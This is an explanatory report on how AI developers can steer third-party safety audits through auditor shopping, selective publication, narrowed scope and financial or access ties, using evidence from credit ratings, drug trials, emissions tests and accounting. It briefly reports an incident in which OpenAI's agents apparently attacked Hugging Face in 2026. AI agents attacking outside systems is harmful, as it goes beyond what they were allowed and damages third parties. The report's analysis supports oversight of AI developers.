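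AI safety also lacks much of what makes a tough test attractive to sellers. In Gill and Sgroi's model, buyers pay more for a product that has passed a tough test because they bear the loss if it turns out to be bad. A business that buys access to an AI model will care whether the model leaks its data, but most victims of a biological attack would not be customers, so buyers have little reason to pay extra for strict proof that such an attack is unlikely. A developer that fails the audit also can't win over a regulator by cutting its price.

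The result changes when prices can't respond to the verdict. In an earlier, fixed-price version of their theory, Gill and Sgroi found that a very mildly tough test was best. They also describe a 2006 paper by Lerner and Tirole, in which the sponsor of a new technology picks the certifier most biased in its favour whose approval would still lead users to adopt the technology.

A developer that needs a regulator's permission is in much the same position as that sponsor. Suppose the regulator allows a release whenever the audit brings the probability that the claim is false below the action threshold of 9.09%. C's support would leave the probability slightly above that threshold, but support from an otherwise identical auditor that supported 35% of false claims instead of 40% would bring it below. That auditor would support 86% of claims like this one, compared with 74% for A and 60% for B,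 so a developer that only wanted permission would choose it. The regulator would then get an audit worth 0.92, whereas B's would have been worth 5.6.

The developer can hire auditor C if the regulator asks only whether an audit took place, because the verdict then doesn't have to persuade anyone. Brundage and colleagues worry that auditing could turn into a "checkbox exercise" of this kind.

Gill and Sgroi also assume that the firm knows how good its product is, but a developer may be unsure whether its safeguards work. A firm that knew no more than its buyers would gain nothing from a tough test. In the example with pessimistic buyers, such a firm would expect to pass the toughest test 12% of the time, and its average revenue would be 20 whichever test it took.

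But a developer that is unsure about its safeguards also has reason to want a good auditor, who can find the faults before they cause an incident. *Would more model evals teams be good*, an early forum post about competition between evaluators, distinguishes companies that need a certificate before they can release a model from companies that want someone to attack their systems to prevent an expensive failure. The first kind may look for a lenient auditor, while the second will want the auditor who finds the most faults, though it may prefer to keep the findings private.

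Developers sometimes choose critics as auditors. Anthropic gave METR's staff broad access to its internal systems after they had rejected part of the company's case about catastrophic risk. Anthropic may have wanted to learn about its faults, or it may have judged that sceptical outsiders would believe only a known critic. Either motive would be a reason to choose a strict auditor, and we can't tell from one relationship which mattered more.

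### Three ways to shop for a verdict

Auditor shopping means picking an auditor, or publishing only some audits, to get a favourable verdict. A developer can hire a lenient auditor, narrow the audit's scope, or commission several audits and publish only the ones it likes.

In the running example, all three lead to about the same share of false claims being supported. C supports 40% of false claims. B supports 38.5% if the developer lets it test only half of the ways the claim could be false. If a developer commissions five independent audits from auditors like A, the chance that at least one supports a false claim is 41%.

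The last figure comes from the chance that every auditor catches the false claim. Each does so 90% of the time, so all five do so 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the time. In general, if each of n independent auditors has a false-assurance rate of f:

Chance that a false claim gets at least one supporting verdict = 1 − (1 − f)^n

The next table shows what happens when a decision-maker sees only one supporting verdict. It assumes that the developer always shows one if it can, and that the decision-maker delays otherwise.

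| Audits commissioned | False claims that get support | Probability the claim is false, given the verdict shown | Value to a reader who knows how many audits there were | Value to a reader who assumes there was one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2.7% | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| 2 | 19% | 4.6% | 4.12 | 4.12 |
| 3 | 27% | 6.4% | 2.57 | 2.57 |
| 5 | 41% | 9.3% | 0 | −0.19 |

With three audits, both readers release the model after seeing the favourable verdict, so both get the same value, although the unsuspecting reader believes the claim has a 2.7% chance of being false when the real figure is 6.4%. With five audits, the real figure rises just above the action threshold. A reader who knows about all five ignores the verdict and delays, as they would have without an audit, while one who doesn't know releases the model and does slightly worse than with no audit.

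The auditors in this example are all competent and honest, and the harm comes entirely from the developer hiding the other verdicts. If the developer published all three verdicts and the decision-maker followed the majority, the audits would be worth 7.22 instead of 2.57. With five audits, the same change would raise their value from zero to 7.76. *Audit Cards (2025)* warns that even technically rigorous evaluations can mislead people if developers report them selectively.

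A developer that hires auditors until one supports its claim will need about 1.1 audits on average if the claim is true. If the claim is false, it will commission about 4.1 on average, even if it gives up after five. The number of audits is therefore strong evidence of whether the claim is true. If four auditors like A reject a claim and a fifth supports it, the claim is more than 99% likely to be false, but a reader who sees only the fifth verdict will think it is almost certainly true.

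Publishing selectively helps a developer most when the auditors make different mistakes. If they all make the same ones, a false claim that fails one audit will fail the rest, and the developer gains nothing by trying another auditor. A varied group of auditors is therefore more useful to a decision-maker who sees every verdict, but it is also more likely to mislead if the developer publishes only the best one.

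A narrow scope is harder to notice, because the verdict may be correct about everything the auditor tested. It can also affect what the developer fixes. *Strategic Evaluation*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, shows that when a fixed, published set of tests leaves out some tasks that matter, a developer may do best by improving its AI model only on the tasks in the set. Drawing tests at random from a larger pool gives the developer a reason to improve more broadly, but repeated testing gradually reveals what is in the pool. The paper is about capability benchmarks rather than safety audits, but a developer that negotiates the scope of an audit also knows in advance which weaknesses the auditor won't look for.

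### What happened with credit ratings

The best evidence about this kind of shopping comes from finance. Credit rating agencies, the largest of which are Moody's, S&P and Fitch, grade bonds and similar investments by how likely they are to default. The organisation selling the investment, called the issuer, usually chooses and pays the agency. Before the 2008 financial crisis, an issuer who disliked a proposed rating could generally decline to publish it and go to another agency. Brian Clarkson, then president of Moody's Investors Service, acknowledged there was a lot of shopping. He added that investors didn't know which agencies had looked at a deal without being hired to rate it.

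Issuers can shop for a favorable credit rating even when every agency is honest. Skreta and Veldkamp, cited in *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010), assumed that every agency reports truthfully and found that issuers have more opportunity to shop when the agencies' information is noisier. Noise makes the agencies disagree more often, so an issuer is more likely to find one rating that is too high, and investors who don't allow for this will overpay. By the same reasoning, AI developers should have more opportunity to shop for auditors when their safety claims are harder to test.

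In Bolton and colleagues' own theory, agencies can also lie. An agency receives imperfect evidence about whether an investment is good, and the issuer pays for the rating only if it decides to publish it. Some investors understand these incentives, while trusting investors take the rating at face value. If the agency gives a good rating against its evidence and the investment then defaults, investors learn that the agency lied and ignore it from then on.

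If enough investors are trusting, two honest agencies produce a worse outcome than one, even though two ratings contain more information. When the agencies disagree, an issuer can publish the good rating and hide the bad one, which it couldn't do if the only agency had rated its investment badly. Competition can still be better if a single agency would lie and two would tell the truth. But Bolton and colleagues find that this never happens in a version of the model where an agency's reputation is worth exactly what it expects to earn later, because a single agency then tells the truth under the same conditions as two.

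Most of the evidence indicates that competition among rating agencies for issuers' business can lower standards. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, found that as Fitch grew into a serious rival to Moody's and S&P, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and those ratings became worse at predicting defaults. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* has more mixed results for ratings of governments between 2000 and 2016. Moody's and S&P's ratings were higher after Fitch gained market share but lower after a smaller agency, DBRS, did. DBRS seems to have been fairly lenient to win business, though pressure from regulators weakened any such tendency.

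It is less clear how much of the damage came from issuers hiding bad ratings. *Credit Rating Crisis (2009)* examined bundles of loans that banks had divided into slices of differing risk, called tranches. Agencies were more likely to later downgrade a tranche that had only one rating, as one would expect if issuers had hidden worse ones. But more than 80% of tranches had two or three ratings, which gave issuers less opportunity to hide bad ones.

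Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, found the opposite pattern in a later study of 2,790 collateralised debt obligations, a particularly complex kind of bundle. AAA tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one. If shopping alone had been the problem, the tranches that satisfied both agencies should have been safer.

Griffin and colleagues think the agencies were catering to issuers, relaxing their standards to avoid losing business. In 716 deals they examined more closely, the two agencies' estimates of the probability of default differed by about 30% on average, even though both nearly always gave the same tranches AAA ratings. When Moody's approach would have allowed 10% more of a deal to be AAA than S&P's, S&P typically went about 7% beyond what its own calculations supported. When S&P was more lenient, Moody's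 adjusted by about 3.5%. Larger adjustments predicted more downgrades later, so the adjustments probably didn't reflect good information that the calculations had missed.

The threat of shopping may therefore have done more harm than the shopping itself. Eric Kolchinsky, a former Moody's manager, told the official inquiry into the crisis that he had managed to refuse just one particularly questionable deal. The banker went to another agency and still got the two AAA ratings he wanted. Strict AI auditors could likewise gradually copy lenient ones to stay in business. There would then be no hidden audits to discover, and two favourable verdicts would be less reassuring than they looked.

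Making issuers publish more ratings seems to have helped only partly. In 2013, the European Union began requiring at least two ratings for these investments. Karimov, Kara and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Regulatory Changes on Rating Shopping and Rating Catering Behavior*, studied 12,469 European tranches issued between 1998 and 2018. After the reforms, investors no longer demanded extra interest when all the agencies gave the same rating, which suggests they were less worried about catering. But signs of shopping persisted, perhaps because an issuer with three ratings could still hide the worst. The study infers this from prices and can't separate the effect of the rules from the effect of the lessons investors had learned in the crisis.

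### When reputation deters lenient auditors

A common reply to these worries is that auditors need people to believe them. If an auditor supports claims that turn out to be false, its approval will lose its value and developers will stop paying for it.

This works when an auditor expects to lose more by lying than it would gain. In Bolton and colleagues' theory, a rating agency tells the truth if its fee for a false good rating is less than its future profits multiplied by the chance of being caught. Suppose an auditor could earn an extra 1 by supporting a claim it believed to be false, and would lose future income worth 20 if caught. It would have a financial reason to be honest only if the chance of being caught was above 5%.

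Bolton and colleagues find that credit ratings are most likely to be inflated in a boom, when more investors are trusting and fewer investments fail. Large or repeat clients also increase the temptation to inflate. They note another theory in which an agency earns a reputation by reporting accurately, then exploits it by selling inflated ratings. A good record is therefore weaker evidence once an auditor has much more money at stake than when it built that record.

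Some of these conditions are worrying for AI. Only a handful of companies develop the most capable models, so one unhappy client could matter a great deal to an auditor that depends on fees. The chance of discovery is also probably low, because false safety claims are much harder to expose than bad bonds. Even after an incident, outsiders may not be able to tell whether the auditor was dishonest, careless or unlucky. Bolton and colleagues assume that investors can always tell after a default, which they admit is somewhat extreme.

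Reputation is a stronger deterrent when the people who rely on an auditor's verdicts are the ones who pay it. Griffin and colleagues cite a study in which competition from Egan-Jones, a rating agency paid by investors, improved S&P's ratings of corporate bonds. The effect of competition may therefore depend on whether auditors compete to please developers or to inform everyone else.

Lenient auditors might keep plenty of customers even if the public knows they are lenient. In Gill and Sgroi's theory, buyers know exactly how lenient the softest test is, and firms still choose it when buyers are already optimistic. Auditors' concern for their reputations also doesn't stop developers from publishing only favorable results, because an honest auditor's reputation doesn't suffer when a developer keeps its rejection secret.

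### Evidence of shopping in AI

There is little direct evidence that AI developers shop for favourable audits. No well-documented case is publicly known in which a developer dropped a strict auditor for a lenient one, or commissioned several audits and hid the unfavourable results.

Complaints about scope are more common. *Fighting scope and frame control from the frontier labs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accuses the leading developers of working hard to control what outside evaluators examine and how reports present the findings. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some testers were getting far less time with models before release. SecureBio had to narrow its tests of OpenAI's Astra for that reason. But a developer in a hurry would cut testing time whether or not it feared the results, and Axios also blames the rising cost of computing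 power. These cases show that developers can narrow an audit, but not that they do so to get a more favorable verdict.

The lack of known cases isn't very reassuring either, because successful shopping for a favourable auditor would be hard to detect. Brundage and colleagues write that outside assessors usually work under individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can strongly influence what is published and when. They want standard terms that would prevent such shopping. Without a record of the audits that developers commission, outsiders can't tell who examined a model but was never asked to publish a verdict, which is the problem Clarkson described.

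Developers may also be more tempted to shop for lenient auditors as the market grows. Until recently there were few auditors to choose from, and most developers that hired one did so voluntarily. Some proposals would have governments license independent verification organisations (IVOs), private auditors that would compete to certify AI developers. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would still choose their own auditors, and suggests compulsory liability insurance instead, because insurers would lose money if they underestimated the risk. Licensing could keep out the worst auditors, but a developer that needed only a certificate would still have a reason to pick the most lenient licensed auditor.

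## How payment, access and other ties change findings

If an auditor has its own reasons to support a developer's claim, the developer doesn't have to hide audits or look for a lenient auditor. These reasons come from ties that give the auditor a stake in its verdict, which can be payments, shareholdings, future work, personal links or dependence on access. A tie matters because of what the auditor would lose by rejecting the claim.

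| Tie | How it can reach the verdict |
|---|---|
| Fee for the audit | A fee that depends on the result rewards a pass directly. A fixed fee has less effect, unless the developer can withhold it. |
| Hope of repeat work | A rejection may cost the auditor its next contract. |
| Consulting sold beside the audit | A rejection endangers a second income, which may be larger than the audit fee. |
| Shares held by the auditor's staff | A damaging verdict makes the auditor's own people poorer. |
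| Jobs moving between auditor and developer | Staff may go easy on a possible employer, or trust former colleagues too readily. |
| Dependence on access | A rejection may mean less time, fewer documents or no access at all to the next model. |

Koivula and Tlaie (2025) point out in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that auditors recruit from AI companies, whose former employees usually have to wait before they can sell their shares. An auditor could therefore employ people who left a developer months ago but still have much of their wealth in it.

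The hope of a future job at an AI company is harder to detect than a shareholding because nobody has to declare it. *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* (Hashim, 2026) compares the flow of outside experts into AI companies to the revolving door between regulators and industry. An entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times as much as a typical American professor in a related field, and Hashim suspects that access to the technology tempts experts even more than the money. One of those experts, the former White House adviser Dean Ball, joined OpenAI in 2026. Ball co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al.), which recommends cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between developers and auditors.

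### Leaning without noticing

In *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002), Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore argue that most bad financial audits come from unconscious bias, rather than from auditors knowingly leaving out serious faults to keep a client. An accountant with a reason to want a favourable answer gives more weight to the evidence for it, and sincerely believes the result.

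In one experiment, 139 auditors at a large accounting firm judged several ambiguous pieces of bookkeeping. Half imagined that the company had hired them, and half that an outside party had. Those who imagined working for the company were on average 30% more likely to decide that its accounts followed the rules. No real client was involved, so none of the auditors stood to gain anything. The experiment doesn't measure how large the effect is when real money is at stake, but it suggests that a tie to a company can bias auditors even when they don't intend to deceive anyone.

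Deliberate lying and unconscious bias need different remedies. Fines and the threat of exposure can deter someone who is considering a lie, but they have little effect on someone who thinks they are being fair. Bazerman and colleagues also expect the bias to be strongest where the evidence is ambiguous, as it often is in AI testing. An auditor has to decide whether a model misunderstood its instructions or ignored them, whether a strange result came from the model or from broken software, and when it has tried hard enough to bring out an ability.

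Even good scientific habits can make an auditor lean toward one verdict if it applies them to only one kind of result. Suppose the balanced auditor A reruns its tests whenever they point to a rejection, because such a serious finding needs confirming, and rejects the claim only if the second run agrees. If errors in the two runs are independent, this is equivalent to accepting the claim when either of two such auditors supports it, which lowers the decision value from 5.2 to 4.12 at a prior of 20%. A buyer can reduce this problem by asking the auditor to decide before testing which results it will recheck.

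### How much suppression an audit can survive

Now suppose that, because of a tie, A turns a share q of its rejections into passes, whether or not it realises this. Its false-assurance rate rises from 10% to 10% + 90% × q, because it now supports some of the false claims it would have caught. Its false-alarm rate falls from 10% to 10% × (1 − q). With the losses in the running example and a 20% prior, the expected loss with the audit is:

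20 × (0.1 + 0.9q) + 8 × 0.1 × (1 − q) = 2.8 + 17.2q

The expected loss without an audit is 8, so the decision value is:

V = 5.2 − 17.2q

This reaches zero when q is about 0.30, so an auditor that would otherwise have been well worth hiring becomes useless if it suppresses about three in ten rejections.

| Share of rejections turned into passes | Probability a supported claim is false (20% prior) | Value at a 20% prior | Value at a 5% prior |
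|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.7% | 5.2 | 3.55 |
| 5% | 3.9% | 4.34 | 3.37 |
| 10% | 5.0% | 3.48 | 3.20 |
| 20% | 7.1% | 1.76 | 2.84 |
| 30% | 9.0% | 0.04 | 2.49 |

Suppression does much less damage at a prior of 5% than at 20%. At 5%, the decision-maker would have released the model without an audit, so a suppressed rejection leaves the outcome unchanged. The audit's value is 3.55 × (1 − q), which falls to zero only if the auditor suppresses every rejection. At 20%, the decision-maker would have delayed the release without an audit, so a suppressed rejection leads to a release that wouldn't otherwise have happened.

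The same reasoning applies to ties that favor rejection, such as dependence on donors who want AI development to slow down. If A turned a share r of its passes into rejections, its value at a 20% prior would be 5.2 × (1 − r). Each percentage point would lower that value by 0.052, compared with 0.172 for each point of suppressed rejections. For a regulator that delays by default, an auditor's ties to the developer would therefore do more harm than equally strong ties to the developer's critics. At a 5% prior, ties to the critics would do more harm, and an auditor that turned 44% of its passes into rejections would have no value.

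Pressure from a developer isn't always harmful, because some of the findings it disputes are mistaken. Of A's 260 rejections per 1,000 claims, 80 are false alarms. Brundage and colleagues want developers to have a structured chance to correct factual errors before an auditor publishes. But overturning a correct rejection loses the decision-maker 100, while overturning a false alarm gains only 10, so the developer's objections help only if they overturn more than ten false alarms for every correct rejection. Even if they overturned all 80 false alarms, also overturning more than eight correct rejections would leave the decision-maker worse off.

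A buyer could easily miss this much suppression. When q is 0.30, A's overall pass rate rises only from 74% to 82%, and detecting that change reliably would take several hundred verdicts both before and after the tie began. No AI safety auditor has a record that long, so estimates of q have to come from fields with more data.

### Ratings, drug trials and emissions tests

Credit ratings offer an unusually clean comparison because the two main American agencies switched from charging investors to charging bond issuers at different times, Moody's in 1970 and S&P in 1974. In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of 797 corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. Moody's gave the same bonds higher ratings than S&P did while only Moody's charged issuers, but the difference disappeared after S&P began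 charging them too.

S&P raised its ratings mainly for bonds that were likely to bring in larger fees or that had lower credit quality, where an agency would have the most reason to please the issuer. The increases followed the fees too closely to be a general correction of earlier strictness, which could have raised ratings without making them less accurate.

A drug company that pays for a trial often also helps to design it. *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome*, a review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues (2017), combined 75 papers that had compared trials with and without industry sponsors. Sponsored trials were 27% more likely to report that the treatment worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. Companies may sponsor trials of more promising drugs, which would explain some of the difference. But the conclusions of sponsored trials also matched their own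 results less often, which a better drug wouldn't explain.

Standard checks of trial quality did not account for the gap. On most measures the sponsored trials were about as rigorous as the others, and they were better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who had received which treatment. Stephan Heres and colleagues (2006) reviewed head-to-head trials of antipsychotic drugs and found that the sponsor's own drug came out ahead in 90% of the sponsored reports, so different companies' trials contradicted each other about which drug was better. They pointed to possible reasons such as the choice of dose for the rival drug and of which patients to include. An AI auditor makes similar choices when it selects the comparison model, the time allowed for each task and the wording of the claim. A reader who checks only that the auditor ran the tests properly won't notice whether those choices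 favour the developer.

In vehicle inspections, as in AI audits, the person who wants the pass chooses and pays the inspector. Thomas Hubbard, in *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?* (2002), studied emissions tests in California and found that drivers were 30% more likely to return to a garage that had passed their car than to one that had failed it. This gave garages a reason to be lenient even if no driver offered a bribe. Lamar Pierce and Jason Snyder, in *Ethical Spillovers in Firms* (2008), followed inspectors who worked at more than one garage and found that they adjusted how often they passed cars to suit each garage's norm. This suggests that a buyer who investigates only the individuals on an audit team will miss the firm's influence on their findings.

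### Enron, and the evidence that ties did little harm

The most frequently cited case is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001. Koivula and Tlaie conclude from it that financial dependence undermines oversight. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. When Carl Bass, one of Andersen's experts on accounting standards, objected to some of Enron's methods, Enron complained and Andersen removed him from matters involving Enron.

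Those fees were well under 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so a rule capping each client's share of firm-wide income would not have caught the problem. The Houston office that did the work depended on Enron much more. Jere Francis (2004), in *What Do We Know About Audit Quality?*, puts Enron's share of that office's fees from listed companies at over 35%. The case shows how a client's displeasure can affect an individual critic, but a single scandal can't show how often fees change verdicts, because conflicted audits that go well are rarely written about.

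Larger studies of accountants are more reassuring. In *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (2002), Mark DeFond, K. Raghunandan and K. R. Subramanyam examined 1,158 American companies in financial distress. The auditor of such a company has to decide whether to warn that it may not survive, a warning the company badly wants to avoid. Auditors who earned more from consulting for the company were no less likely to give the warning. In an earlier study, *Does Size Matter?* (2000), J. Kenneth Reynolds and Jere Francis compared large and small clients within the local offices of the biggest accounting firms. The offices were, if anything, stricter with the clients they depended on most.

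Selling other services may help an auditor find faults. In a 2004 study by William Kinney, Zoe-Vonna Palmrose and Susan Scholz, companies that bought more tax advice from their auditor later had to correct their accounts less often. That could be because the tax work taught the auditor about the business, or because careful companies buy more tax advice.

Evidence about the revolving door is also mixed. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) found that credit analysts gave inflated ratings to their future employers before changing jobs, but not to the other firms they rated. But *The Job Rating Game* (Kempf, 2020) found that analysts whom investment banks later hired had been more accurate than their colleagues. The hope of a job can make people work harder to show their skill. That hope is most dangerous when the possible employer is the company being judged,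 as it often will be for an AI auditor.

The reassuring studies are mostly about accountants. Investors can sue accountants who approve false accounts, and a company's bankruptcy soon shows whether its accountant should have warned them. AI safety auditors have so far faced little of that pressure, and false safety claims may stay hidden for years, so the auditors' position is closer to that of the emissions inspectors. The most direct evidence that these ties affect findings is an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factory pollution auditors reported more truthfully once the factories no longer chose and paid them.

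### Auditors' ties at the end of 2026

METR has gone further than most auditors in refusing payment. It takes no money for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, and it took none for its investigation of how OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. METR is funded mainly by donations from foundations and individuals, with some money from government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and the European AI Office.

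METR has also tightened its rules on donations. In *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, an earlier appeal for funds, METR's chief executive Beth Barnes was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and the total stayed below half of METR's funding. METR now refuses any donation made by, or at the direction of, an employee of a leading AI company.

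METR also has other ties to developers. They give it what it calls "significant" free use of their models, and Barnes explained that several companies provide this for research even when METR isn't evaluating anything. A developer that wanted to punish a bad verdict could therefore disrupt METR's other work by withdrawing access. According to NPR, METR has disclosed that free computing and access to unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. It shares a research centre with some of their staff, and people working directly on one assessment had close personal relationships with company employees. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* notes that Barnes worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind before founding METR.

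METR's donors could bias its findings in the opposite direction, since several of them fund work on catastrophic risks from AI and may expect to hear that the risks are serious. This tie is weaker than dependence on a single client, because a donor doesn't usually have a product that depends on a particular finding. A buyer still has reason to ask how often METR's findings have favoured a developer.

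Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators deserve fair compensation, so Apollo generally asks its clients to pay the market rate. It refuses work where payment depends on the outcome, and it doesn't accept grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. It also keeps anyone with a financial interest in a company off that company's evaluation. These rules deal well with outcome-based fees and shareholdings, but they can't remove the hope of repeat work, which comes with having paying clients.

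Accenture has a tie like Andersen's. It evaluates Anthropic's models and has a separate business relationship with the company to promote Anthropic's tools to other businesses. According to NPR, neither company's press release addressed the possible conflict.

Other professions limit how much of an assessor's revenue can come from one client. American rules bar a credit rating agency from issuing a rating requested by a client that provided 10% or more of its revenue in the previous year. The international ethics code for accountants sets the threshold at 15% for audits of public-interest companies. If fees stay above that level for two years in a row, an outside accountant has to review the audit, and after five years the auditor normally has to step down.

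Specialist AI auditors would struggle to meet either limit. Six companies signed the White House accord on outside audits. An auditor that earned all its income from them in equal parts would get 16.7% from each, which is above both limits. To stay below 10%, it would have to earn more than 40% of its income elsewhere. Accenture, with annual revenue of around $70 billion, would easily meet both limits, but Andersen met them too. A useful limit would have to apply to the team or subsidiary doing the audit as well as to the whole firm.

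A revenue limit also doesn't stop a company from restricting an auditor's access. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR had no fee to lose, but OpenAI still decided what METR could see. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that the scope caused friction inside OpenAI, where the vice-president for research and safety wanted to keep outsiders away from the company's intellectual property. The inquiry went ahead in a limited form. METR and Redwood Research later assessed OpenAI's safety systems in a pilot, after which METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR could share.

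METR's report on the attack nevertheless set off widespread alarm about AI safety, so dependence on access didn't stop it from publishing bad news. Redwood has less to lose if it is cut off from official work with developers, which Buck Shlegeris writes would be a disappointment but no threat to its existence. A buyer should value this independence in an auditor, though an organisation that can do without access may also know less about the systems it judges.

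### The dismissals at OpenAI

An auditor also depends on the developer's employees, who know where the problems are. This dependence became the subject of a public dispute in October 2026, after OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had also worked on the company's response.

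In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI says the three researchers it fired had more than once broken clear rules on handling sensitive information, in ways that went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. OpenAI denied in an internal memo that it fires people for raising concerns. The company had been looking for the source of a leak about the design of its models. According to The Wall Street Journal, its security staff examined the researchers' phones and found that some of them had exchanged disappearing messages with Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood's chief scientist, whom METR had contracted to help analyse the records of the attack. OpenAI said it had not approved the messaging app, Signal, but that using it wasn't the only reason for the dismissals.

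The researchers deny sharing confidential information and say they never received a written explanation. Balesni says OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety groups, though the company had authorised his discussions with Greenblatt about a safety proposal. Korbak says OpenAI objected to how he communicated with METR, but he replies in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) that "talking to METR was my job". Wang says OpenAI fired her for repeatedly opening an executive's email, though she had earlier asked the company to remove her access to it. She says she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. Greenblatt denies leaking anything to reporters.

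The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. A company can have a real leak to investigate and still use the investigation against people it finds inconvenient, and employees can break rules while sincerely believing they followed them. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, reports that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers because of OpenAI's history, but accepts that OpenAI might have good reasons it can't easily publish. The researchers feared the company would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR. That had not happened by November, when OpenAI named METR one of its four embedded assessors.

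The effect on other employees could matter to auditors whichever account is true. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties. Suppose a quarter of the false claims that A catches are found only because employees speak freely. If employees stopped speaking freely, A's false-assurance rate would rise from 10% to 32.5% and its decision value would drop from 5.2 to 0.7, even though A still reported everything it found.

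The three asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, and the company said it strongly agreed with their recommendations. Before the audit begins, a buyer should ask for these rules, including which employees the auditor may talk to, whether a manager will be present, and what happens to someone who tells the auditor something unwelcome. OpenAI's later restrictions on Apollo's conversations with staff are at least clear, but they may deter the employees with the most to tell.

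### When the best-informed experts have ties

A buyer could avoid most ties by hiring auditors who have never worked with an AI company, but those auditors would probably find fewer faults. Barnes says developers' safety arguments increasingly depend on details of how they trained their models, so METR has to recruit people who might otherwise work for those developers.

The suppression formula can be used to compare the two risks. Suppose the alternative to A is an auditor with no ties and less expertise, who misjudges 20% of false claims and 20% of true ones. At a prior of 20%, that auditor is worth 2.4. A is worth more as long as its ties lead it to suppress fewer than about 16% of its rejections. If the independent auditor's error rates were 15%, A's limit would be about 8%. Expertise can therefore justify some ties, but the acceptable level of suppression falls quickly as the independent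 auditor becomes more accurate.

Disclosing a conflict of interest is the easiest remedy, but it sometimes makes the bias worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked volunteers to guess the value of coins in a jar, with help from advisers who had a better view. Advisers who were paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Advisers who earned more when the guess was too high suggested about $20 if the guessers didn't know about this incentive, and about $24 if they did. The guessers who knew made some allowance for the bias, but not enough. The advisers may have felt freer to exaggerate after the conflict was disclosed, or may have expected the guessers to discount their advice.

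Disclosure works better when the adviser can get rid of the conflict. Sah and Loewenstein found in *Nothing to Declare* (2014) that advisers who would have to disclose a conflict tended to avoid having one. A duty to disclose may lead an auditor to sell its shares or turn down a consulting contract, but the auditor would still need access to the model.

Even with perfect disclosure, the reader doesn't know how far the verdict has moved. If A suppressed half of its rejections, a trusting reader with a 20% prior would have an expected loss of 11.4. A reader who knew the size of the bias would ignore A's support and have an expected loss of only 8, the same as with no audit. Disclosure would reduce the loss by 3.4 but would not provide any of the 5.2 reduction that an honest audit would have given. Disclosure is enough on its own only when the tie is small or when others can check the finding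 themselves, as they can with a log of a model giving dangerous help.

Recusal, which means keeping a person with a tie to the developer off the audit, suits ties that belong to individuals. If one tester owns shares in the developer or is married to someone who works there, another tester can take over, provided the first has no say in the report. Recusal can't help when the whole organisation depends on the developer for contracts or free computing. In a small field, it may also remove the only person who knows how to run the test.

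Limiting the expert's role can then keep their knowledge without relying on their judgement. The expert with ties designs and runs the tests, while someone without ties decides in advance what counts as a failure, reads the full record and writes the verdict. If A suppresses 20% of its rejections and the second person restores half of them, the audit's value rises from 1.76 to 3.48. The arrangement fails if the expert also decides which tests to leave out, because the second person can't restore a finding that nobody recorded. The person writing the verdict therefore needs a list of the tests the expert considered and dropped, and either enough technical knowledge to ask why or an adviser without ties who can help.

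## Appointing and paying an auditor so that the developer cannot steer the result

Having someone other than the developer appoint and pay the auditor is a more thorough remedy than disclosure or recusal. The best evidence that this works comes from factories in Gujarat, India.

### The Gujarat experiment

Gujarat requires its more polluting factories to submit an environmental audit every year. Ordinarily, each factory hires and pays a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollution and reports to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. They took all 473 factories that were eligible for these audits in two industrial regions, and randomly chose 233 of them to spend two years in the new system. It made four changes:

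- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900) per audit. Other factories paid about 24,000 on average, which was usually less than a proper audit cost.
- Engineering colleges that couldn't compete for the work made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later.
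- In the second year, an auditor's pay depended on how closely its readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

In the ordinary system, 29% of audits falsely reported that pollution was within the legal limit. That figure includes audits of factories that obeyed the limit, so the rate among factories that broke it must have been higher. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they looked plausible. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory was within the limit. Pollution from the factories they audited also fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest factories.

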